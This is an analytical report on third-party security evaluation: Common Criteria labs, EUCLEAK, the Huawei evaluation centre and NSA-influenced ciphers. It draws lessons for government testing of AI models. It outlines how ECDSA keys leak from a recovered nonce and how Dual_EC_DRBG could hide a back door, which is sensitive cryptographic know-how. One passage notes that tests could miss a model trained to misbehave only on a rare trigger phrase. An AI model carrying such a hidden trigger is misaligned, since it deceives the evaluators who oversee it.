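Perhaps no laboratory could have done the job properly. The researchers suspected that a thin circuit hidden in the card slot would defeat any small, cheap terminal, though they had not built such a circuit. If they were right, the laboratory should have told APACS that the requirement was unrealistic. It may have, but only APACS and the other readers of the report would know.

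AI companies could exploit the same ambiguity. A developer could truthfully say that a government institute "tested" its model even if the model did badly. The institute can prevent this by publishing at least its verdict.

### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

A product can properly earn a high-level certificate and still have a serious flaw. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), published in September 2024, showed that Infineon's security chips could leak secret keys through faint electromagnetic signals. The flaw affected every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7. Roche, who works at NinjaLab, a small French security company, estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the two highest grades of vulnerability testing.

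The chips use a method called ECDSA to sign messages. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where d is the long-term secret key, h represents the message, and r and s form the signature. N is a publicly known number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the secret key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Infineon's software calculated k⁻¹ in a series of steps whose timing depended on the numbers involved. The software multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but the random number was too small to hide k properly. Roche held a probe near the chip, measured the timing and worked out k.

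The attacker needs a few minutes with the device, must open its case, and then needs between an hour and a day of computing. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. The attack therefore mainly threatens people whom a skilled thief would single out, and Roche advised owners to keep using their YubiKeys because they still protect against much more common attacks. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how a client later asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

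The figure of 80 evaluations assumes that every version of Infineon's software had the flaw. Roche demonstrated the full attack on two products, found strong signs of the flaw in two newer chips, and inferred the rest. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied the inference. Even half that number would be embarrassing for the laboratories, because they had the source code, while Roche had to work out the software's design from its signals during a project that stretched over two years with long breaks.

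The 80 evaluations were almost certainly not independent attempts to find the flaw. If they had been, and each had a 5 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98 percent. Janovsky and colleagues report that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, partly because other laboratories can't see the confidential records. A laboratory that has already accepted a piece of code has little reason to look at it again. Repeated government tests of AI models may have the same weakness if the same people run the same secret test each time.

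Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, Yubico and the German and French authorities in April 2024, more than four months before publishing. Yubico replaced Infineon's software with its own in May, but owners cannot update a YubiKey they already have. Infineon had a working fix by July.

### What the public documents revealed

Although the certificates had not prevented the flaw, Roche used them to learn which products contained Infineon's chips. They had also been useful after researchers found ROCA, a different flaw in Infineon's chips, in 2017. A warning that circulated among EU governments that June named only a few affected products, and Estonia did not learn that its national identity cards were vulnerable until September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

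Janovsky and colleagues later built software that searches the public certification documents for links between products. It connected 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those products. It could not automatically trace Estonia's card from the June warning, but an expert who recognised the shared software library could have found the connection. Public documents can also help attackers choose a target, but in these cases they seem to have helped defenders more, since a government has to know that a card is faulty before it can replace it.

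### Flaws in certified products

The same researchers compared 5,356 current and expired certificates with a public database of security flaws. They found at least one flaw for 362 certificates, or about 7 percent. Their software could match only 13 percent of the certificates to products in the database, so the true figure is probably much higher. About 59 percent of the flaws became public after certification. The rest were already public when the product received its certificate, although the manufacturer may have repaired some of them.

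They also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer flaws, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between assurance level and number of flaws was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between assurance level and the average severity of the flaws was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less serious flaws.

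This is limited evidence that stricter evaluation works. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in rank, and manufacturers that pay for a higher level may be more careful to begin with. The analysis left out smart cards because their makers rarely report flaws to the database, so we can learn little from it about chips like Infineon's.

Certificates also become less useful over time because each one covers a particular version of a product. A manufacturer that repairs a flaw may therefore lose a certificate it could have kept by leaving the flaw alone. The scheme lets manufacturers make minor changes without a full new evaluation, but the explanations are often secret. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates to products with known flaws. In several cases, a flaw was dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, but the reasons were given only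 in the unpublished impact analysis report, so buyers cannot judge them.

### Supervision, shared profiles and the EU scheme

The main defence of the Common Criteria is that governments license the laboratories and a government body checks each evaluation before issuing a certificate. GCHQ argued that this involvement counters any race to the bottom. The payment terminals partly support GCHQ's argument, since they had skipped the government check. EUCLEAK is better evidence against it because the chips had gone through the whole process.

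Shared profiles make it harder for a manufacturer to leave out awkward features. Kaluvuri and colleagues reported in 2014 that the participating countries had agreed to write a common profile for each class of product, which every product in that class would have to meet. Their data gave some reason to expect this to help. Security functions still varied considerably among products that followed a profile, but much less than among products that followed none.

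Since February 2025, the European Union has had its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, EUCC. It requires manufacturers to watch for vulnerabilities after certification and analyse the effect of any they find. National authorities supervise the scheme, and certification bodies can suspend or withdraw a certificate. These rules address outdated certificates more directly than the conflict of interest, since manufacturers still pay for their evaluations.

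Drimer and colleagues proposed a stronger incentive. The certification body would pay a reward to anyone who found a flaw in a certified product on which the public had to rely, $10,000 for a product at level 3 and $100,000 for one at level 4. Careless laboratories would then cost their own regulator money. This would work well for a terminal that anyone can buy for $20, but it would be much harder to apply to an unreleased AI model or a classified test, because the people most motivated to find the mistake could not get access to either.

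## Britain's Huawei evaluation centre: a company-owned laboratory under government supervision

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, owned and paid for the British laboratory that tested its equipment. Makers of Common Criteria products also pay their testers, but unlike them, Huawei could not choose a more lenient laboratory. The British government vetted the staff, led the choice of director and approved the list of products to test. A supervisory board published yearly reports from 2015 to 2021, and those from 2018 onwards were highly critical of Huawei's engineering.

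### How the centre worked

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the government. British operators were putting more Huawei equipment into critical networks, and officials wanted reasonable assurance that this did not threaten national security. The managing director at the time called the centre a sign of Huawei's "commitment to building mutual trust", according to Information Age.

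Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had concerns about the arrangement and reviewed it in 2012. The UK government's first annual *HCSEC Report* says that the National Security Adviser responded in December 2013 by recommending an oversight board, which began work in early 2014.

A senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the Oversight Board. From 2016 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled GCHQ's cyber security work, and the NCSC's chief executive took over as chair. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

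The centre had 30 employees in 2016 and 39 at the end of 2020. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The checks usually took six months, during which recruits worked under escort. One recruit who failed them in 2018 had to leave.

GCHQ also led the appointment of the managing director. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes the 2015 appointment. A GCHQ official chaired the interviews, Huawei's global cyber security officer sat on the panel, and GCHQ and Huawei had to agree on the candidate. They chose David Pollington from Microsoft to succeed Andrew Hopkins, a former senior manager at GCHQ.

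The centre ran two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, engineers tested one piece of equipment by itself. In a solution evaluation, they copied part of an operator's network and attacked the equipment as it would be used there. They had Huawei's source code for both. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and three solution evaluations, and they aimed to test every relevant product at least once every two years. The operators, the NCSC and the centre set priorities together, and the NCSC approved the plan.

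### Ernst & Young's audits of independence

The Board commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for the audits, and the auditors held the same clearance as the centre's staff. Huawei still had some influence, because the Board's chair and deputy chair had to agree on the auditor.

The auditors examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and whether Huawei supplied what the centre asked for. They never reported a major concern, but their January 2016 audit noted that the chief executive of Huawei UK could set the bonus of the centre's managing director and might use it to influence the centre. The Board had known about this risk from the beginning and accepted it.

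The same audit found that GCHQ's information security arm had let an encryption key expire, so the centre could not send it evaluation reports for about four and a half months in 2015. Operators still received their reports, and the centre raised serious problems with GCHQ directly. But the auditors pointed out that GCHQ used the reports partly to detect undue influence.

Later audits found other small failures. In 2019 Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the operators did, although all three concerned low-impact issues. At the end of 2020 the letter delegating control of money and staff to the managing director expired before Huawei had issued a new one. Six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested from Huawei that year also arrived late.

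An audit of this kind can detect interference that leaves a trace in budgets, contracts or delivery dates. The Board had excluded technical competence from the audit's scope, so it could not show how well the centre found flaws. The auditors also did not examine physical security, access to the centre's computers, or whether a company-owned laboratory was a sensible arrangement. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, reviewed the technical work separately and always praised it. That review was independent of Huawei, but GCHQ had helped to choose the centre's leaders and direct its research, so it was partly judging its own project.

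### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The early reports were reassuring. The Register (2015) found little detail in the first, in which the Board mainly said that the centre was properly run. In 2016 the Board included more technical information and said that Huawei's code was improving but remained below good industry practice. It still concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated".

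That changed in 2018, when the Board offered only limited assurance. Telecoms Tech News (2019) describes this as the first report in which the Board could no longer say that the risks had been mitigated. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher, finding "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence" and no material progress on the previous year's problems.

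The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei's promised improvements had worked. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, from four releases. The newer one had only six, from two releases, but it still contained code that appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

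The centre also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory. If a program copies more data than the destination can hold, an attacker may be able to take control of it. Safe versions of these functions check the size first, and Huawei's rules required them. In one part of the base station that handled untrusted data, about 11 percent of direct calls to one family of copying functions still used unsafe versions. Some code also gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so that a reader would think it checked the size. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

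The NCSC believed that the defects resulted from poor basic engineering, not Chinese state interference, and warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. Its explanation is plausible, since a government planting a backdoor would presumably prefer one that its rivals could not use. But the judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, so it was not evidence that Huawei's equipment contained no deliberate backdoor. Chinese hackers could also exploit accidental flaws as easily as other attackers could.

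The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) kept the verdict of limited assurance and reported that the number of flaws found had risen significantly. The NCSC thought this was because the centre had got better at finding them and had examined some especially poor components, not because Huawei's products had got worse.

One of the flaws found in 2019 was of "national significance". The Board did not identify it, but it probably belonged to a group of critical flaws the Board described in fixed-access equipment, which connects homes and offices to broadband. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk. Huawei's repairs fixed the flaws but added a command that could switch off other protections. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* says the problem was fixed before anyone could exploit it. The Board said only that, to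 the best of the NCSC's knowledge, the flaws had not been exploited in Britain.

The last published report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), found that Huawei had repaired every flaw the centre reported in 2020, but that the overall quality of its engineering had not improved.

The centre tested only Huawei's equipment, so a reader of its reports could not tell whether an operator would be safer buying from Ericsson or Nokia.

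### Matching the inspected code to the deployed software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary that runs on the equipment. Flaws are much easier to find in source code, but operators install the binary. If Huawei had built its products from different code than it showed the centre, even a perfect inspection would have proved little about those products.

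The centre therefore tried to establish binary equivalence. Its engineers would build a product from the source code in Banbury and compare the result with the version Huawei had released from China. The two did not have to be identical, since builds can differ harmlessly, for example in the date they record, but the engineers had to be able to explain the differences.

The centre's first attempt to rebuild the product, in 2011, failed because Huawei had not sent it all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the parts needed for the features that British operators had bought, which sounds more like convenience than deceit. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

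Access to the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's build process was so disorderly. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier projects, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. By early 2019 the centre had managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could use that version. The Board had limited confidence that even Huawei knew what was in a given build.

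A year later the centre had verified eight builds. Huawei had set up a special project to achieve this, and the NCSC doubted that the progress would last because Huawei's usual way of making software still did not routinely produce equivalence. The centre also had many versions to check, since Britain's four operators used five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on tests done in other countries.

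The Board's 2016 verdict therefore looks too generous. When the Board declared the risks sufficiently mitigated, Huawei was still sending incomplete code and the centre had not yet verified a match for any product. The Board said at the time that matching was "very challenging", but did not mention the missing code. Neither did the audit findings it published that year, although the auditors were checking whether Huawei supplied the information the centre needed.

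A successful match showed only that the centre had inspected the right software, which could still be full of flaws. It provided no evidence about the hardware, which became more important when American sanctions forced Huawei to replace some components.

### What the Board published and withheld

The Board said it published technical detail to justify its lower level of assurance and to help operators who were not members. It explained why it distrusted Huawei's engineering without giving readers enough information to break into a network.

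| Subject | What the Board published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in 2018 | "Several hundred" flaws and issues; common types, such as default passwords | A list of the flaws and how to exploit them |
| 4G base station software | Number of OpenSSL copies; share of unsafe functions | Which ten known flaws it contained and where |
| Outdated operating system | Its security weaknesses; share of circuit boards replaced | Its name and the number of boards affected |
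| Nationally significant flaw | Its existence and the delay in telling Huawei | Its technical details |
| Testing programme | Number of evaluations and operators covered | A full list of the equipment tested |

Commercial secrecy explains the last row. A list of the equipment that an operator wanted tested would reveal its plans for new services. When an MP asked about 5G equipment in 2019, the government refused on these grounds to say what the centre had and had not evaluated, as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office* records. Customers therefore could not tell whether an operator was using equipment that the centre had not examined.

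The OpenSSL figures made the Board's criticism much harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They may have helped attackers a little by suggesting old flaws were worth trying, but anyone able to attack a base station could probably have learned the same thing by scanning its software.

Operators and the NCSC received the full results. Huawei normally received them at the same time so that it could begin repairs. For the nationally significant flaw, however, the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details until people in Britain had assessed and reduced the danger. The delay protected British networks from a leak at Huawei, but networks elsewhere may have had to wait longer for a repair.

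Such delays are sensitive because GCHQ both protects British communications and spies on foreign ones, and many foreign operators use Huawei equipment. There is no evidence that GCHQ exploited a flaw the centre had found, but a foreign operator would have had to trust that it had not.

The Board's published reports, at least, contained its full assessment. Each year from 2016, the members agreed that they needed no confidential annex, and according to the 2016 report the same was true in 2015. Huawei's representatives also approved the text, which makes it hard to argue that GCHQ distorted the findings.

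### Huawei's response

In 2016 Huawei rejected a report by the centre that criticised its disorderly software build process. The NCSC later concluded that the centre had been right. By the end of 2018 Huawei had accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years transforming its software engineering.

The Board welcomed the money but described it as an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities". It had reason to be sceptical, because Huawei had made similar commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement. The Board had also just asked for a plan to repair a single product, the 4G base station, and, after extending the deadline, received a document that mostly described how Huawei's processes were supposed to work.

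Huawei was better at repairing particular faults, such as the outdated operating system, when the Board pressed it. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, despite the pandemic, while 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter to update or replace.

### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

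Despite the Board's criticism and two years of limited assurance, ministers decided in January 2020 that operators could keep using Huawei's equipment within limits. One condition was that the centre continue its work.

In May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, restricting the company's access to components made with American technology. On 14 July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

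The official explanation did involve the centre. The NCSC feared that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the NCSC and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some of those products. The centre had begun to see this problem in late 2019, when it received products that Huawei had modified because of earlier sanctions. It expected to need more staff time and expertise to examine the new hardware.

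That technical argument is reasonable, but it is difficult to separate from the political one. Washington had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, and TelcoTitans' *All National Security Council (NSC) articles* summarises the July decision as a retreat under American pressure. The centre's findings had not been enough to remove Huawei, and the timing strongly suggests that the company would have stayed, at least for a while, without the new sanctions.

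The evaluations still mattered to the engineers who ran the networks. Operators received details of hundreds of flaws a year, and the NCSC could make Huawei fix the worst ones. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, the government told Parliament that because of the centre's work, it knew more about Huawei's risks than any other country did. The Board had no power over what operators bought, so judging the centre only by whether it led to a ban would be unfair.

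### The centre since 2021

The sanctions also made it hard for the centre to buy testing tools, because it was part of Huawei UK. On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American sanctions list. Huawei still owned the company indirectly.

The June 2021 report was the last to be published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to stop publishing to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. The government did not explain the decision at the time. The Board's rules had always left distribution to the National Security Adviser's discretion, so ministers could end publication without changing any law.

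In June 2024 the government confirmed that the Board itself had ended. It said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Outsiders can see less of these arrangements than they could of the Board.

Huawei equipment was still in British networks at that point. The government had issued a legal direction in October 2022 with twelve requirements for removing it, and a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024) mentions remaining deadlines at the end of 2025 and 2027. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists the company that holds the centre as active in Banbury, with accounts for 2024 and a routine filing in December 2025. The public does not know how many products the centre still tests or what it finds.

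### Testing an AI model from a distrusted supplier

Checking that the deployed version is the one that was tested can be much easier with AI. If the supplier releases the files containing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, an evaluator can publish a short digital fingerprint of those files. Any user can then check in minutes that their copy matches. DeepSeek released the weights of the models CAISI tested. But if customers reach the model through the supplier's own computers, the supplier can change the model or its instructions after the test, and the evaluator may never know.

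An AI model is much harder to inspect than Huawei's code. The engineers in Banbury could read the code and explain why a particular line was dangerous. Nobody can read a model's weights so thoroughly, so an evaluator has to rely heavily on how the model behaves in tests. Those tests could easily miss a model trained to misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase. The closest thing to source code is the training data and the program that trained the model. Repeating the training to see whether it gives the same weights would be extremely expensive, and small random differences would probably prevent an exact match.

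An AI evaluator could be as careful as the NCSC to separate a defect from its cause. If a Chinese model writes insecure code or has safeguards that are easy to bypass, the evaluator can report this without alleging sabotage.

The centre's funding and access would be harder to copy. Huawei paid for the laboratory, handed over its code and accepted public criticism because it wanted to sell equipment to British operators. Even then, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to test in 2020. A company that gives its model away has less to lose if a government dislikes the model, so the government would probably have to offer something, such as permission to sell to hospitals and public agencies, to see the training data or have flaws repaired.

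## Ciphers approved with the help of an intelligence agency

Like GCHQ, the NSA spies on foreign communications and protects its own country's. Since the 1970s it has also advised on which ciphers, or methods of encryption, the public should use. If the agency knows that a cipher is weak, it can warn people or secretly read their messages, but it can't do both for long. Some of its old secrets have become public, so historians can compare what outsiders suspected with what the agency was hiding.

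### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM offered one, and the Bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. *Data Encryption Standard*, NIST's short history of the project, says that two of the people involved were former NSA employees who worked with their old colleagues to make sure the cipher met the technical criteria. The Bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

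Outside cryptographers worried that the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages, was too short. IBM had used 128 bits in an earlier cipher, but a DES key had only 56, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day.

They also worried about the S-boxes, eight tables that DES uses to replace small groups of bits with others. IBM had consulted the NSA about the tables, and neither would explain how IBM had chosen the numbers. The tables were public, but outsiders didn't know what a good table looked like, so they couldn't rule out sabotage. A Senate committee investigated and concluded in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The committee published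 only an unclassified summary, so sceptics had to trust the committee as well.

The explanation emerged after Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, around 1990. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the differences pass through it. Poor S-boxes let some differences through much more often than would happen by chance, which reveals parts of the key.

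DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages to break it, but would have needed only about 2^21 (two million) if the S-boxes had been chosen at random. Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that this resistance was deliberate, and described safeguards the team had included from the start. According to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, the IBM team had known about the attack in 1974 and had to keep it secret for 18 years for reasons of national security.

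The part of DES that looked most suspicious was therefore one of its strengths. Its weakness was the key length, which had been public all along. An NSA historian later wrote, in a declassified account, that the agency had asked for a 48-bit key and compromised with IBM on 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA seems to have wanted a cipher that had no mathematical shortcuts but that an organisation with enough computers could break by trying every key.

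Keeping the attack secret also left other designers unprepared. Japan's telephone company published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir broke it easily. But according to NIST's history, publishing DES gave independent researchers a serious cipher to study, and their research eventually uncovered the attack.

### How the Dual_EC_DRBG generator could hide a back door

Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG is a program that starts with a secret number, s, and produces a long stream of numbers that look random. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number by adding together that many copies of it. Multiplying is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to work out the multiplier from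 the starting point and the result.

In slightly simplified form, the generator makes two calculations at each step, where x( ) means the first coordinate of a point:

output = x(sQ)

next s = x(sP)

Now suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one output can reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

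The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. With that number, the eavesdropper can calculate every later output and any key that a computer makes from those outputs.

The generator removes 16 bits from each output before releasing it, but this gives little protection because the eavesdropper can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and check each against the next output. Anyone who doesn't know d would have to calculate it from P and Q, which is practically impossible. P and Q look the same whether or not somebody kept d.

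### Approval, warning and withdrawal

The NSA provided the generator, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, admitted in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014) that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify the generator. It was far slower than the alternatives, and researchers had found that its output was slightly biased. Emails that NIST later released show that Kelsey had asked in 2004 where Q came from. A consultant on the project replied that the NSA had vetoed generating Q openly, and that the consultant was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

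Users could have protected themselves most simply by generating their own P and Q, and NIST included instructions for doing so. But the certification scheme discouraged this, because manufacturers had to use the official constants to get a FIPS 140 certificate.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a number like d. They were careful not to accuse anyone of doing so. NIST left the generator in its standard for another six years.

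In September 2013 journalists reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA effort to weaken encryption standards. *The New York Times* linked the effort to the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST told people to stop using the generator and, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), withdrew its support the following April. Most experts had long distrusted the generator and few products used it, but the security company RSA had made it the default in a popular toolkit. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

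Nobody has published d, so the evidence that the NSA kept it is circumstantial but strong. Such a generator can also help other attackers. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American company, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced that Q in 2012, apparently to read customers' traffic. Because the generator was already there, the intruder could create a back door by changing little more than one number.

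### The 2014 review of NIST

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to examine how it set cryptographic standards. The committee consulted experts including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. Its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes the experts' individual reports, so readers can see where the experts differed.

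The reviewers concluded that NIST had ignored concerns about the generator because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). These two problems reinforced each other, since NIST had little choice but to trust advice it lacked the expertise to check.

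The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and involve outside researchers more. A summary by NIST (2014) lists clarifying its relationship with the NSA as a separate recommendation. The committee said NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. As NIST pointed out, federal law directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA, partly to avoid conflicting standards.

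NIST published a formal response the following February (NIST, 2015). In 2016 it opened an international contest for post-quantum ciphers, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and invited anyone to attack the candidates. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke one of them, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before NIST could make it a standard.

### The unexplained seeds of the US elliptic curves

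Outsiders also had doubts about the elliptic curves that NIST approved in 2000 for digital signatures. The NSA had generated these curves, and websites and phones came to depend on them. To show that it had not deliberately chosen weak ones, the agency calculated part of each curve's formula by putting a long number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles a number so that nobody can work backwards from a desired result to a seed. But the NSA never explained where the seeds had come from.

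That omission could have let the NSA choose a weak curve without anyone noticing. Suppose the agency secretly knew how to break one curve in every billion. It couldn't design a seed that led to a weak curve, but it could try about a billion seeds, find one that did and publish it. The published seed would look like any other. No one outside the agency knew of such a class of weak curves, but DES had shown that the agency could know of attacks that others did not.

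An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying to find it. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had found the answer in less than half an hour. The seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator that used the computer's clock to choose its starting point. Valsorda reproduced the result, as *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) describes, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Anthropic or the NSA.

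This makes a back door much less plausible because it leaves the NSA far fewer seeds to choose from. A clock that counts seconds allows about 31.5 million starting points in a year. If the agency took one seed from each starting point and one curve in a billion were weak, it would have had only about a 3 percent chance of finding a weak curve, and it published several curves. A predictable generator does no harm here because the seeds are public, though it would be disastrous for making secret keys.

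The NSA may have lost the explanation rather than hidden it, as the misremembered joke suggests. A short note in 2000 would have prevented 26 years of suspicion.

### What outsiders could infer from the NSA's silence

The NSA's silence concealed a strength in DES, almost certainly a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, and nothing of note in the elliptic curves.

| Case | What the NSA did not explain | Answer | How outsiders learned it |
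|---|---|---|---|
| DES | How IBM chose the S-boxes | They resisted a secret attack | Academics rediscovered the attack, and a designer then spoke |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | How it chose P and Q | It probably kept a number that predicts the output | Cryptographers showed it was possible, then Snowden leaked documents |
| Elliptic curves | Where the seeds came from | An ordinary random number generator | Claude found the generator, and Valsorda reproduced the result |

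Outsiders did have some clues. They could show that Dual_EC_DRBG allowed a back door, but to suspect the curves, they had to assume an unknown kind of weakness. They could also see that in 2005 the NSA had approved one of the disputed curves for protecting Top Secret information, which would have been reckless if foreign mathematicians might find a flaw in it. Such approval would be much less reassuring for a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG, because only someone who knows d can use the back door.

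The NSA could have removed most of the doubt about the generator and the curves by choosing the constants with a public procedure that anyone could repeat. DES was a harder case, because fully explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the attack they resisted. An outsider in 1977 could not have known that this was the reason for the secrecy.

### The 2026 cryptography findings

AI models can now find weaknesses in ciphers, so AI companies face the NSA's old choice of whether to publish them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could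 publish them with little risk.

Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack, because the code takes only a few hours to recover keys from a weaker version of the scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a proof of it, but a human expert still has to check that it proves the right theorem.

The companies handled their later discoveries very differently. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly reported them to the government and restricted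 access to them. The companies would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

By then the government had alarmed many people. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in use. They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers immediately. In its advisory, the agency called the combination of the discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

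These messages are compatible, since an attack that is impractical today may be practical in a few years, and spies already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. But the public couldn't tell which ciphers were in danger. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed but could not give details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which includes much of the internet. If the warning is right, the NIST curves may have a serious weakness after all, though not because of their seeds.

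The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should change their ciphers quickly. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value.

Outsiders had also struggled to guess what the companies knew. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that they were not withholding encryption breakthroughs. A week later, two of the companies said they were withholding important findings. It's hard to say how wrong the guess was without knowing how serious the weaknesses are.

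NIST sets the civilian standards, but it issued its own statement (NIST, 2026) only on 3 December, a day after the NSA. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks NIST should have spoken first. His *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) argues that NIST should speak for the government and that independent cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to discuss them. The second proposal may be hard to carry out, because even naming the affected cipher could tell attackers where to look, although Prince had already told them roughly where.

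### The NSA's request to pause research

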